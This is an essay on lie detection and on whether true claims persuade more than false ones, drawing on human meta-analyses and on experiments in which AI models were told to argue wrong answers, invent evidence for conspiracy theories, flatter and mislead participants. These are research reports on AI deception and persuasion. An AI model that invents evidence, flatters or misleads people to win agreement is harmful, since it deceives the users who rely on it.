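Each detail added to a story makes it less likely that the whole story is true, as Klein and Warfield observed, but details that can be checked also give the listener a way to test it. If the stranger names his bank, his auditor and the dates of his trades, a few phone calls could show whether he is lying.

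The argument from entanglement holds in a narrower form. A liar can remove the contradictions within his story, but he has less control over whether it contradicts outside facts. A story is good evidence only once the listener has found that it agrees with facts the speaker could not arrange, and it is better evidence if the speaker didn't know which of those facts the listener would check.

A stated intention gives a listener few facts to check. If the stranger says he means to return the woman's money, most of what could prove him wrong hasn't happened yet. She can ask his earlier clients whether he returned their money and check who controls the account. His explanation of why he would never cheat her may be consistent, but that is little evidence of his honesty, because he wrote all of it himself.

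## Whether people's lies sound less convincing than their truths

The stranger's account of his intentions gives the woman few facts to check, so she will probably rely on her impression of him. Psychologists have tested such impressions for decades by asking some people to lie and others to tell the truth, then having a third group judge who is lying. The judges usually do slightly better than chance.

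### How often judges are right

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 reports on such experiments, in which 24,483 judges assessed 4,435 speakers. The judges didn't know the speakers and had no special training or equipment. In a typical experiment, 41 judges each heard 16 messages, half of them lies and each about 52 seconds long.

On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They did better on truths than on lies because they tended to believe people. They believed 61.3% of the truths but caught only 47.6% of the lies, so they believed the other 52.4%. A judge's belief in a speaker therefore has a likelihood ratio of 61.3/52.4, or about 1.17. If the woman is an average judge and starts out 80% confident that the stranger is honest, a good impression of him should raise her confidence to 82%, and a bad one should lower it to 76%.

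Few groups of judges did much better. The most accurate group was right 73% of the time, and much of the difference between groups came from chance. Police officers and others who detect lies for a living have generally done no better than lay people. Groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths, which suggests they were more suspicious but no better at telling lies from truths.

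Bond and DePaulo consider the judges' ability nontrivial and point out that it is larger than more than half of the effects that social psychologists have measured. Even so, it may be of little use to someone with one decision to make.

The experiments also differ from the stranger's pitch in that speakers in more than half of the groups had no special reason to succeed, and most lies harmed nobody. Higher stakes may not make liars easier to catch, because speakers who badly wanted the judges to believe them looked more deceptive whether or not they were lying. Bond and DePaulo suggest this happens because people imagine a liar as tormented by guilt and the fear of exposure. An honest person who worries about not being believed can look that way too, while a fraudster who feels no guilt may not.

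### What liars do differently

Judges could fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few signs to find. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, compared the behaviours that make people seem deceptive with the behaviours that go with actual lying. They concluded that the main problem is that the signs of lying are weak. They also found that judges strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59), so persuasive speakers who seem competent will also tend to seem honest.

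*Cues to Deception*, a 2003 meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, is the standard collection of possible cues to lying and covers 158 of them. They measured each cue by its effect size, d, which is the difference between the average lie and the average truth divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual accounts vary. The median d across 88 of the cues was only 0.10, so the scores of liars and truth tellers overlapped by 96%.

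The cues closest to what makes an argument convincing did somewhat better. The last column of the table shows how often a randomly chosen true account would score higher than a randomly chosen lie, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Cue | Effect size (d) | True account scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 0.30 | 58% |
| Logical structure (how consistent and coherent the account is) | 0.25 | 57% |
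| Plausibility | 0.23 | 56% |
| Median of 88 cues | 0.10 | 53% |

Lies sound a little less convincing than truths, at least in these experiments. If the woman counts a story as plausible when it scores above the midpoint between the average truth and the average lie, she will find about 55% of true stories and 45% of lies plausible, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Vrij and colleagues (2020) note that plausibility, though weak, ranked eighth among 50 cues, yet five of the six best-known methods for assessing what people say leave it out.

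Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, argues that many of the reported effects may be greatly inflated. Suppose liars and truth tellers don't differ in any of the 158 cues, and researchers test each cue once. The usual standard lets chance produce a "significant" result 5% of the time, so about eight cues will still appear to work. If journals prefer significant results, readers will hear about those eight but few of the others.

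Small experiments can exaggerate the differences between lies and truths. With 20 liars and 20 truth tellers, a difference is significant only if d, its standardized size, is at least about 0.64. If the real figure is 0.10, every significant result will be more than six times too large or point in the wrong direction. Luke's simulations showed that a modest preference for publishing significant results could have produced much the same published record even if no cue to lying worked. The evidence for a cue also tended to weaken as more studies examined it. Some cues may still be real, but if Luke is right, it is hard to tell which.

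Defenders of behavioural cues reply that researchers have mostly studied trivial lies and looked at one behaviour at a time. Liars spoke at a higher pitch than truth-tellers when they had a strong reason to succeed, with an effect size of 0.59, but there was almost no difference when they didn't. Dividing the studies this way means that each figure rests on fewer of them, though, which is one of the conditions that worry Luke. Combining cues helps, but Hartwig and Bond estimated in 2014 that even the best combination would classify no more than about 70% of statements correctly.

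### People who look honest

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, proposed truth-default theory to explain why people believe so many lies. According to the theory, people assume others are honest and don't consider that they might be lying unless something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with known facts. Levine thinks this is usually sensible, because most people are honest most of the time.

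The arithmetic supports him. If 80% of speakers are honest, someone who believes all of them is right 80% of the time. Someone who judges each speaker as accurately as the average judge in Bond and DePaulo's collection is right only 59% of the time. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. The woman can find another manager if she wrongly turns away an honest one, but she may lose everything if she believes a thief.

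Levine (2018) is sceptical of attempts to detect lies from behaviour, because the cues are at best probabilistic. People all over the world still believe that behaviour reveals lies, and especially that liars avoid eye contact.

In experiments that Levine and colleagues published in 2011, whether judges believed a person depended far more on how honest he looked than on whether he was honest. Judges saw recordings from two sets. One contained truth tellers who looked honest and liars who looked dishonest, and the other contained the reverse. Judges did well on the first set and worse than chance on the second. In one experiment, the choice of set accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy. The speakers who seemed honest were confident, friendly and engaged, and they gave plausible explanations, all of which also help to make someone persuasive.

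If looking honest has nothing to do with being honest, judges should be right exactly half the time. Levine attributes their small advantage over chance to a few people who are very bad at lying. If one liar in seven gives himself away to everybody, and judges believe 61.3% of all other speakers, whether they are lying or not, the judges will catch 47% of the lies, almost exactly the share Bond and DePaulo found.

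On this account, a judge's average accuracy overstates how well she can spot a competent liar. The woman's good impression of the stranger shows that he isn't a hopeless liar, but it doesn't help her tell a capable thief from an honest manager. Madoff evidently wasn't a hopeless liar, since he kept up his fraud through several examinations.

Psychologists know less about good liars than about average ones. In *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars*, Verigin, Meijer and colleagues (2019) surveyed 194 people about how well they lied, how often and by what methods. People who rated themselves as better liars reported telling more lies a day, mostly face to face, to friends and colleagues, and about unimportant things. They said they relied heavily on verbal strategies, most commonly embedding lies in true information, and that they tried to keep their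 stories simple and plausible.

This survey is weak because it asked liars to describe their own lying. People who think they lie well may be wrong, since a friend who sees through a small lie will often say nothing. But the strategy they describe makes sense. A man who spent Tuesday evening with his mistress can describe Monday's dinner with a colleague as if it had happened that night. He remembers the restaurant, the food and the conversation, and only the day is false, so his account will be as detailed and consistent as a true one.

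### Methods that examine what people say

Since behaviour reveals so little, many researchers have turned to the content of statements. German psychologists developed criteria-based content analysis to assess children's testimony about sexual abuse. A trained assessor checks the interview transcript for up to 19 features that should be more common in accounts of real events, such as fragments of conversation, unexpected complications and admissions of forgetting. Someone making up a story may not think to include a complication such as a missed bus, and may avoid admitting that they forgot something for fear of looking suspicious.

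Reality monitoring comes from research on how people distinguish their own memories of real events from things they have only imagined. Real memories tend to contain more sights, sounds, places and times, while imagined ones contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. An assessor looks for the same differences in another person's account. The method doesn't catch honest mistakes, since a witness who vividly remembers something that never happened will pass.

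Oberlader and colleagues combined 55 studies of these two methods in a 2016 meta-analysis and found an average effect size of about 1, with no significant difference between the methods. An effect of that size would let an assessor classify about 69% of statements correctly. In 2021 they analysed 71 studies with techniques that correct for selective publication, but only one of these techniques passed their reliability tests. Its results indicated that the methods work, but results varied so much between studies that the real effect could be anything from moderate to large. This partly answers Luke's objection.

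Investigators who use the verifiability approach count only the details they could check, such as a card payment, a place with a security camera or a named companion. A liar wants to give details to seem honest but fears that someone will check them. He can avoid that risk by giving details that nobody can check, such as what he was thinking as he walked.

In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether ordinary people could use this idea without training. The researchers used 64 handwritten accounts of what students had been doing on campus for the past 15 minutes. Half of the students told the truth, while the others had just pretended to steal an exam and made up an alibi. Trained assessors found an average of 8.3 verifiable details in the true accounts and 3.5 in the false ones.

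In two of the experiments, with 338 participants in all, one group rated how truthful the accounts were and could use any cue they liked. On a scale from −100 to 100, they gave true accounts an average of 27 and false ones 25, which is no real difference. A second group rated only how verifiable the accounts were, and averaged 39 for true accounts and 17 for false ones. A third group rated only how detailed they were, and averaged 37 and 15. When the researchers used each account's average rating to sort truths from lies, the truthfulness ratings were right 50% to 52% of the time, the detail ratings 65% to 67%, and the verifiability ratings 69% or 70%.

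The people who rated truthfulness had read the same details in the same accounts, but their overall impressions kept them from using that information. American airports took nearly the opposite approach after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with a $900 million programme that taught security staff to watch passengers for 92 different cues.

In another of the experiments, four interviewers questioned 44 people face to face and scored their answers for detail from 0 to 10. Believing everyone who scored at least 6 gave the right verdict on 91% of the truth tellers and 67% of the liars. The table compares these results with the average judge's, again for a listener who starts out 80% confident that the speaker is honest.

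| Judgment | Truths believed | Lies believed | Likelihood ratio | Belief in honesty if speaker passes | Belief in honesty if speaker fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General impression (Bond and DePaulo) | 61% | 52% | 1.2 | 82% | 76% |
| Score for detail (Verschuere and colleagues) | 91% | 33% | 2.7 | 92% | 34% |

The second row is probably too optimistic, because it comes from one small experiment and the other experiments found weaker effects. In the last two, people who judged only the amount of detail were right 59% and 66% of the time, against 54% and 59% for people who also considered three other cues. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated this comparison with 549 new participants. Those who judged only detail were right 67% of the time if they had an explicit rule for turning their rating into a verdict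 and 62% if they didn't, against 64% for those who considered all four cues. The advantage of ignoring the other cues was small at best, although all three groups did better than judges usually do.

Verschuere and colleagues also warn that their liars were following instructions and had little to lose, and that their truth tellers were willing and able to describe a recent event in detail. Detail is probably less useful when honest people have a reason to say little or are describing something other than an event. Neither criteria-based content analysis nor reality monitoring was designed for the stranger's promise to return the woman's money, because a promise isn't a memory. His account of the last ten years is closer to what these methods can assess.

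### When liars know the method

Any of these methods could stop working once liars learn what assessors look for. Vrij, Kneller and Mann tested this for criteria-based content analysis in 2000 by explaining some of the criteria to a group of liars before they gave their accounts. These liars scored about as well as truth-tellers. A liar who knows that mentioning a missed bus or a lapse of memory makes an account seem honest can easily add one, just as he can learn to speak plainly.

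Liars can also imitate the amount of detail in a true account, especially by borrowing details from something that really happened. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity*, describe total detail as the best of the frequently studied verbal cues. If that became widely known, liars would have a good reason to give more detail.

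The verifiability approach is harder to defeat in this way. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) warned some participants that an investigator would look for details he could check. Truth tellers who were warned added more of these details, but liars did not, so the warning made the two groups easier to tell apart. This fits Spence's condition, because an honest speaker can easily give true details that someone can check, while a liar who gives false ones risks exposure.

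A liar can still offer checkable details that are true but irrelevant. If the stranger names a real bank and gives its correct address, counting verifiable details will make him seem more honest, although a thief could easily look up the same information. The useful details are those that would be false if he were a thief, such as a statement that this bank holds his clients' money and that he can't withdraw it.

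Computers can apply such methods to far more text than human assessors can, and can find patterns that nobody has thought of. In 2023, Loconte and colleagues trained a language model on true and false statements about people's opinions, memories and plans. It classified new statements of the kinds it was trained on much better than people usually do, but it did far worse when it was trained on two kinds and tested on the third. The model had apparently learned how people lie about particular subjects in particular experiments, and a fraudster's pitch would be a new subject.

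General-purpose AI systems are also poor at telling lies from truths. Markowitz and Levine (2025) had AI judges assess recorded interviews from earlier lie-detection research. In short interrogations, the AI judges identified 86% of the lies but only about 20% of the truths, because they judged most speakers to be lying. Their average accuracy was about 53%, much like that of human judges.

### How people discover lies

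Outside the laboratory, people seldom have to decide within a minute whether someone is lying, and they can learn things that the speaker didn't tell them. In 2002, Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall discovering that someone had lied to them. Most had found out from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often long after the lie. Hardly any had relied only on how the liar spoke or behaved at the time. The students could describe only lies they had discovered, so the study can't show how many they missed. Later studies have found the same pattern, and experiments have found that people who see a speaker judge the speaker's honesty more accurately when they also know something about the situation.

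Many liars avoid giving details that can be checked, so the woman learns more from such a detail than from her impression of the stranger, even before she checks it. She would learn much more by checking it, for instance by calling his bank.

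## Whether audiences are moved more by true claims than by false ones

Most speakers in the lie-detection experiments only described where they had been or what they had done. But the stranger is arguing for something, and he can keep talking until the woman agrees. Researchers can test whether the truth helps a speaker like him by having one person argue the true side of one question and the false side of another. The truth advantage is how much more persuasive, if at all, speakers are when they argue the true side.

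AI models have made such experiments much easier to run, because a model will argue for whatever answer it is given, thousands of times and with about the same skill. Most of the models in the main studies date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well argue better. The speakers in these studies didn't choose their sides, so most of the results concern whether a claim is true rather than whether its speaker is honest.

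### How often people would have agreed anyway

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for right answers in a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Most of the quiz takers chatted about each question with a persuader, who was either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model that Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer, and they paid the human persuaders for success. The quiz takers knew the persuader might not be helpful.

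Persuaders appeared to have a large advantage when they argued for the right answer. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. A quiz taker's agreement was therefore evidence that the persuader's answer was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 for Claude and about 2.4 for humans.

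But the quiz takers already knew many of the answers. One question asked whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong. A persuader who argues for Neil will nearly always get agreement, however bad the argument is. A control group who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. If each of them had had a silent partner with a randomly assigned answer, they would have picked the partner's answer 70.2% of the time when it was right and 29.8% of the time when it was wrong. That ratio is also about 2.4, the same as for human persuaders and higher than for Claude.

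The control group makes it possible to separate what the persuaders added from what the quiz takers already knew. (The share of right answers is lower than the agreement figures suggest, probably because about a third of the questions were forecasts, and the persuaders could only guess which answer would turn out to be right.)

| Persuader | Side | Questions answered correctly | Change from working alone | Effect on the odds of a right answer |
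|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.2% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points | multiplied by 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points | divided by 1.9 |
| Human | right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points | multiplied by 1.5 |
| Human | wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points | divided by 1.4 |

Measured in percentage points, Claude lowered the share of right answers slightly more when it argued for the wrong answer than it raised that share when it argued for the right one. But as Liu and colleagues point out, people who start at 70% have more room to fall than to rise. Comparing odds corrects for this and shows almost no truth advantage for either kind of persuader. The gap was wider in a follow-up study with another model, DeepSeek v3, whose arguments raised the share of right answers by 8.3 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered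 it by 17.5 points when it argued for the wrong one.

Because the persuaders were equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer, talking to them did not improve quiz takers' average accuracy. Quiz takers got 70.2% right with a human partner, the same as people working alone, and about 69% with Claude.

The ratio of 1.9 is correct for an onlooker who knows only that a quiz taker agreed with Claude. The quiz taker has already used what she knew about the moon landing to decide whether to agree, so if she also treats her agreement as evidence with a ratio of 1.9, she counts that knowledge twice.

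### When the listener has little to go on

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, got about half of them wrong, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model released in February 2025 and since retired. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie.

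On the last of the five questions, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer. In the first two experiments, this was a question the participant had felt very unsure about. The model changed people's minds 79% of the time in the first experiment and 89% in the second, and it was not detectably more persuasive when arguing for the true answer. In the first experiment, it did slightly better with false answers (82%) than with true ones (76%), though chance could explain the gap.

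True answers persuaded more often than false ones when listeners were confident in their first answers. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations from all four experiments in which the adviser's earlier record did not indicate whether it was now right. AI advisers succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.14. The researchers then estimated how this gap depended on the listener's confidence in her first answer.

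| Confidence in first answer | True claim changes her mind | False claim changes her mind | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1.01 |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 1.28 |

Almost all of the difference came from people who were confident and right. They resisted false arguments much better than unsure people did, while people who were confident and wrong accepted the truth nearly as easily as anyone else. This fits Dow's reading of Aristotle, since a speaker arguing for the truth has no more to draw on than one arguing for a falsehood when listeners have few beliefs about the subject.

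Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on these questions, however. 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability didn't protect people from false arguments either. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade.

In the third experiment, some participants saw only a message that named an answer as correct, instead of having a conversation. The comparison is clearest among people who never learned whether their own answers were right. On the first four questions, when the message contradicted their answer, they followed it 25% of the time if the message's answer was true and 32% if it was false, so the true answers weren't simply more plausible. In conversation, the model succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 48% with false ones.

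Talking seems to have exposed some weaknesses in the false cases, as the first view would predict. But the gap was small in participants' first conversations, at 65% against 59%. It grew over the next three. Each participant's adviser was always right or always wrong, so growing trust or distrust may explain part of the increase.

### When the speaker may invent evidence

A participant in another study was 49% confident that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after a conversation in which an AI model supplied invented evidence for this, then fell to 10% after a second conversation that rebutted the false claims.

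In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the model arguing against a theory was nearly always on the true side.

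The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, without its safeguards. Belief in the theory started at about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. The model raised it by 13.6 points on average when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. In both experiments, the difference between the size of the increase and the size of the decrease could be due to chance.

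Very large changes of mind were more common when the argument was true. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, and the same pattern appeared in the later experiments. The scale may explain part of the difference, since someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40. It may also be that only a true case is strong enough to make many people abandon a view altogether.

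True claims also had more effect than false ones on what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. After hearing the case for the theory, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by no more than 8.8 points with any model, which could be due to chance.

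Belief alone can't explain this gap, because beliefs had moved about equally far in both directions. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe, since spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. If so, the woman might learn something by asking herself whether she would recommend the stranger to a friend, though nobody has tested that.

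### Speakers who refuse or give up

The truth can also have an advantage because some speakers argue badly for falsehoods or decline to argue for them. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The case against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but the case for it now raised belief by only 4.6. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support the theory, the model failed to do so, often arguing against it instead. Even when it did support the theory, it had only 64% of ordinary GPT-4o's effect.

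This supports part of the first view. A speaker who has to stick to the truth finds false conclusions harder to defend than true ones, but can still defend them. The model moved people toward the theories even though only 5.9% of the claims it made for them were clearly false. It picked suggestive facts and left out their context, as the advocate did with his clues. In the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief in the theories by about 11 points.

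In the fourth experiment, four newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2, were told they could invent evidence. The first three raised belief by 16 to 23 points when promoting the theory and lowered it by 17 to 25 when arguing against it. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14.0 points. A listener who knew that GPT-5.2 often refuses to defend false claims would have some reason to trust a claim it did defend, but the woman has no such information about the stranger.

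In the study by Jones and colleagues, models abandoned their assigned answer partway through 8.0% of conversations when it was false, but in just one of 1,467 when it was true. Some false answers were especially hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The correct answer is day 9, and GPT-4.5 conceded in 54% of the conversations in which it was supposed to argue for day 5.

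When the listener initially disagreed, an AI adviser that conceded succeeded only 8% of the time, compared with 71% for one that didn't. Concessions may therefore account for part of the measured truth advantage. The adviser conceded in only 12 of the 677 conversations used to calculate the ratio of 1.14, but without those 12 the advantage falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Excluding them may also hide a real effect of the truth, because some listeners may have made the adviser concede by arguing well. GPT-5, the adviser in the fourth experiment, never conceded in 702 conversations, and a determined liar wouldn't concede either.

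### What makes a case persuasive

If some features that make arguments persuasive are also more common in true arguments, then persuasiveness is at least indirect evidence of truth. The best candidate is the amount of evidence a speaker offers. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models, the most advanced of which dated from early 2025. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Strategies that led a model to make more factual claims generally shifted opinions more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim.

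Political opinions have no agreed right answers, so the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 individual claims instead of comparing true conclusions with false ones. They tried several ways of making the models more persuasive. In one, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the listener's mind most. The best training method raised persuasiveness by 51% and the best instruction by 27%. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

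If a process rewards only changes of mind, an invented fact counts for as much as a real one when the listener can't tell them apart. The same danger arises when developers train a model on people's approval. Human liars tend to be short of details, but a model can generate any number of them. When instructed to use evidence, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average, so nobody could have checked them all.

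In the quiz, Liu and colleagues found that Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders. Claude also used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely", and its use of these words statistically explained part of its advantage over humans. Jones and colleagues found that AI advisers that flattered the listener or made misleading statements succeeded more often. Neither study deliberately varied these features, so they may be correlated with success without causing it.

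In the first conspiracy experiment, participants rated the model's arguments slightly stronger when it promoted a theory (4.11 out of 5) than when it opposed one (3.84). They also said that the promoting model told them more that was new to them, as would be expected if it was making things up. Suppose a listener calls an argument strong when she rates it above the midpoint between these averages. If ratings follow a bell curve, she will call about 57% of the arguments for a theory strong and 43% of the arguments against one. Her judgment that an argument is strong then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.8, so it is weak evidence that the conclusion is false. The ratio would probably be higher on other subjects, because these participants had chosen theories they already found partly believable.

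Arguing fairly doesn't seem to make a speaker much less persuasive. In *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999), the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed experiments and found that, compared with messages that ignored opposing arguments, those that raised and answered them were somewhat more persuasive, while those that raised them without answering were slightly less persuasive. An honest speaker can therefore raise opposing arguments and still be convincing if he can answer them, but a dishonest speaker can choose objections he knows how to answer. In the conversations Jones and colleagues collected, AI advisers acknowledged the listener's point of view more often when they were defending a false answer.

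### Speakers who believe what they say

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues comes closest to the woman's problem, because the researchers knew some of the advisers' own opinions. These advisers answered the questions themselves before the researchers randomly assigned them a side to argue. On the last question, they succeeded 50% of the time when they argued for their own first answer and 48% when they argued against it. Taken at face value, these rates give a likelihood ratio for sincerity of 1.04. A listener who was 80% confident that the adviser was sincere should become 81% confident after being persuaded.

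The two averages are nearly equal, but they conceal large differences.

| The adviser argued for | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer he had first chosen | 56% | 43% |
| The answer he had first rejected | 74% | 26% |

Advisers did worst when they defended a false answer that they had rejected, the case most like an ordinary lie. They did best when they defended a true answer that they had rejected, and so were right by accident. Suppose that honest speakers always argue for what they believe and are right 90% of the time, while liars always defend a false claim that they have rejected. Honest speakers would then succeed about 55% of the time and liars 26%, a ratio of 2.1. After a successful argument, a listener who had been 80% confident that the speaker was honest would be 89% confident.

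That is the best evidence in these studies for the first view, but it is fragile because it rests on 123 conversations divided among four groups, and many of the advisers' first answers were probably close to guesses. Also, each question had only two answers and the adviser always argued against the listener's first answer, so an adviser who argued for an answer he had rejected was always talking to someone who had rejected it too. If both had started with the right answer, the question may have been easy, which would make the false answer hard for anybody to defend. The advisers were also ordinary participants, who had probably had much less practice at deceiving people than a professional fraudster.

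Overall, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. In the same experiment, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones. True answers seem to have helped the AI less than they helped the humans, perhaps because a better persuader depends less on being right, but the study was too small to establish this difference.

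Even when they argued for the true side, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One human adviser claimed that the helium in a balloon makes it "defy gravity".

### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

Someone who talks to the same adviser many times might learn how far to trust it. Jones and colleagues tested this by making the adviser right about all, half or none of the first four questions. In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, an adviser that had always been right persuaded them 95% of the time, while one that had always been wrong still persuaded them 61% of the time. In the second experiment, participants didn't learn the answers, and the two advisers persuaded them 90% and 89% of the time, respectively.

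The third experiment repeated the test with final questions that participants had already answered correctly and with great confidence. On these questions, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, the adviser that had always been right before persuaded participants 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong did so 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that chance could explain. People without feedback had resisted many of the bad adviser's earlier arguments, but they didn't conclude that the adviser itself was bad.

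The quiz takers in the study by Liu and colleagues did become more suspicious. Over the ten questions, Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while its success with right answers hardly changed. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one agreed with Claude 61% of the time afterward, compared with 73% before. The study's questions were easier, so quiz takers had more chances to catch Claude in a plain error, and they lost money if they believed it.

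Even people who know that an adviser has been wrong may not know why. At the end of their first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were mistakes, and how likely it was that someone had told it to mislead them. People whose adviser had always been wrong gave average ratings of 5.7 for mistakes and 5.9 for deliberate misleading. The adviser was a model that had been instructed to mislead them and could have answered correctly. A listener who can't tell error from deceit may keep treating a deceiver as merely careless.

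If the stranger is a thief, the account statements he sends the woman will look like feedback and show steady gains, so she needs information from somebody else. The conspiracy experiments suggest that such information can help even after a deceiver has persuaded someone. When a second conversation corrected the false claims from the first experiment, belief in the theories fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

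### Why the measured advantages differ

The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. Liu and colleagues count everyone who ends up agreeing with the persuader, including people who would have agreed anyway. Jones and colleagues count people who give up their own answer. The conspiracy experiments measure how much people's beliefs change, so a small change in many people can look the same as a large change in a few.

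The table shows how much a listener's trust would rise if she took each study's figures at face value. The assumptions are the same as in the earlier example: honest speakers are right 90% of the time and dishonest ones 50%, a speaker's chance of convincing the listener depends only on whether the claim is true, and the listener starts out 80% confident that the speaker is honest.

| Speaker | Convinces if the claim is true | Convinces if it is false | Likelihood ratio for the claim | Belief in honesty if he convinces |
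|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human persuader (Liu and colleagues) | 85% | 35% | 2.4 | 84% |
| Silent partner (Liu and colleagues' control group) | 70% | 30% | 2.4 | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Liu and colleagues) | 89% | 46% | 1.9 | 83% |
| Human adviser (Jones and colleagues) | 65% | 33% | 2.0 | 83% |
| AI advisers, pooled (Jones and colleagues) | 81% | 71% | 1.14 | 81% |

The silent partner earns as much trust as the human persuader, although he has said nothing. This shows that the raw quiz figures would mislead a listener who has already taken her own knowledge into account. The figures for advisers are less misleading because they cover only people who disagreed at first, but they also depend on how much those people knew.

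An AI model's advantage when arguing for true claims may also depend less on truth than it seems. Jones and colleagues point out that in their experiments, the true answer was also the one the model would have given if asked directly. Models may argue better for whatever their training favours. If so, a model whose training favoured a falsehood might argue more persuasively for the false side.

The measured advantage was smallest for people in the woman's position. She knows little about the stranger's fund, isn't confident of her own view, and nobody will tell her the right answer before she decides. For listeners who are only 50% confident, the estimated ratio for being persuaded by an AI adviser is 1.01, which would leave her trust in the speaker at 80%.

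## Whether an opponent or a questioner exposes the false argument

In almost all of those experiments, the listener heard only one side. An old reply is that truth wins once someone challenges the falsehood. John Milton made it in *Areopagitica* (1644), his pamphlet against the licensing of books, asking who ever knew truth to lose "in a free and open encounter". John Stuart Mill was more cautious in *On Liberty* (1859). He denied that truth always survives persecution, but he thought free discussion corrects errors over time. He also thought people should hear the case against their opinions from someone who believes it.

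The woman with the savings could challenge the stranger by questioning him herself or by finding someone to argue against him.

### Questions that hold something back

The lie-detection experiments showed that a questioner who relies on her impression of a speaker does little better than chance. Strategic use of evidence, a technique that psychologists developed for police interviews, gives her more information to judge by. The interviewer gathers evidence beforehand and reveals it only after the suspect has told his whole story.

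The technique relies on liars leaving out incriminating facts when they speak freely and denying them when asked directly, a pattern described in *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of methods that examine what people say. Suppose the police have camera footage of a man collecting a package at a railway station. If they show it to him first, he will admit he was there whether or not he is guilty, and if he is, he will give a harmless reason. If they first ask how he spent the afternoon, perhaps 90% of innocent men will mention the station, but only 40% of guilty men will. A guilty man is then six times as likely as an innocent one to leave it out (60% against 10%).

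The interviewer can also reveal the evidence in steps. She might first say she has information that he visited the station recently, and only later that a camera filmed him there at half past seven. The review reports that moving from vague to precise evidence worked best at separating liars from truth tellers. A liar who changes his story at each step contradicts what he said before. The SEC's examiners let Madoff explain his contradictions away.

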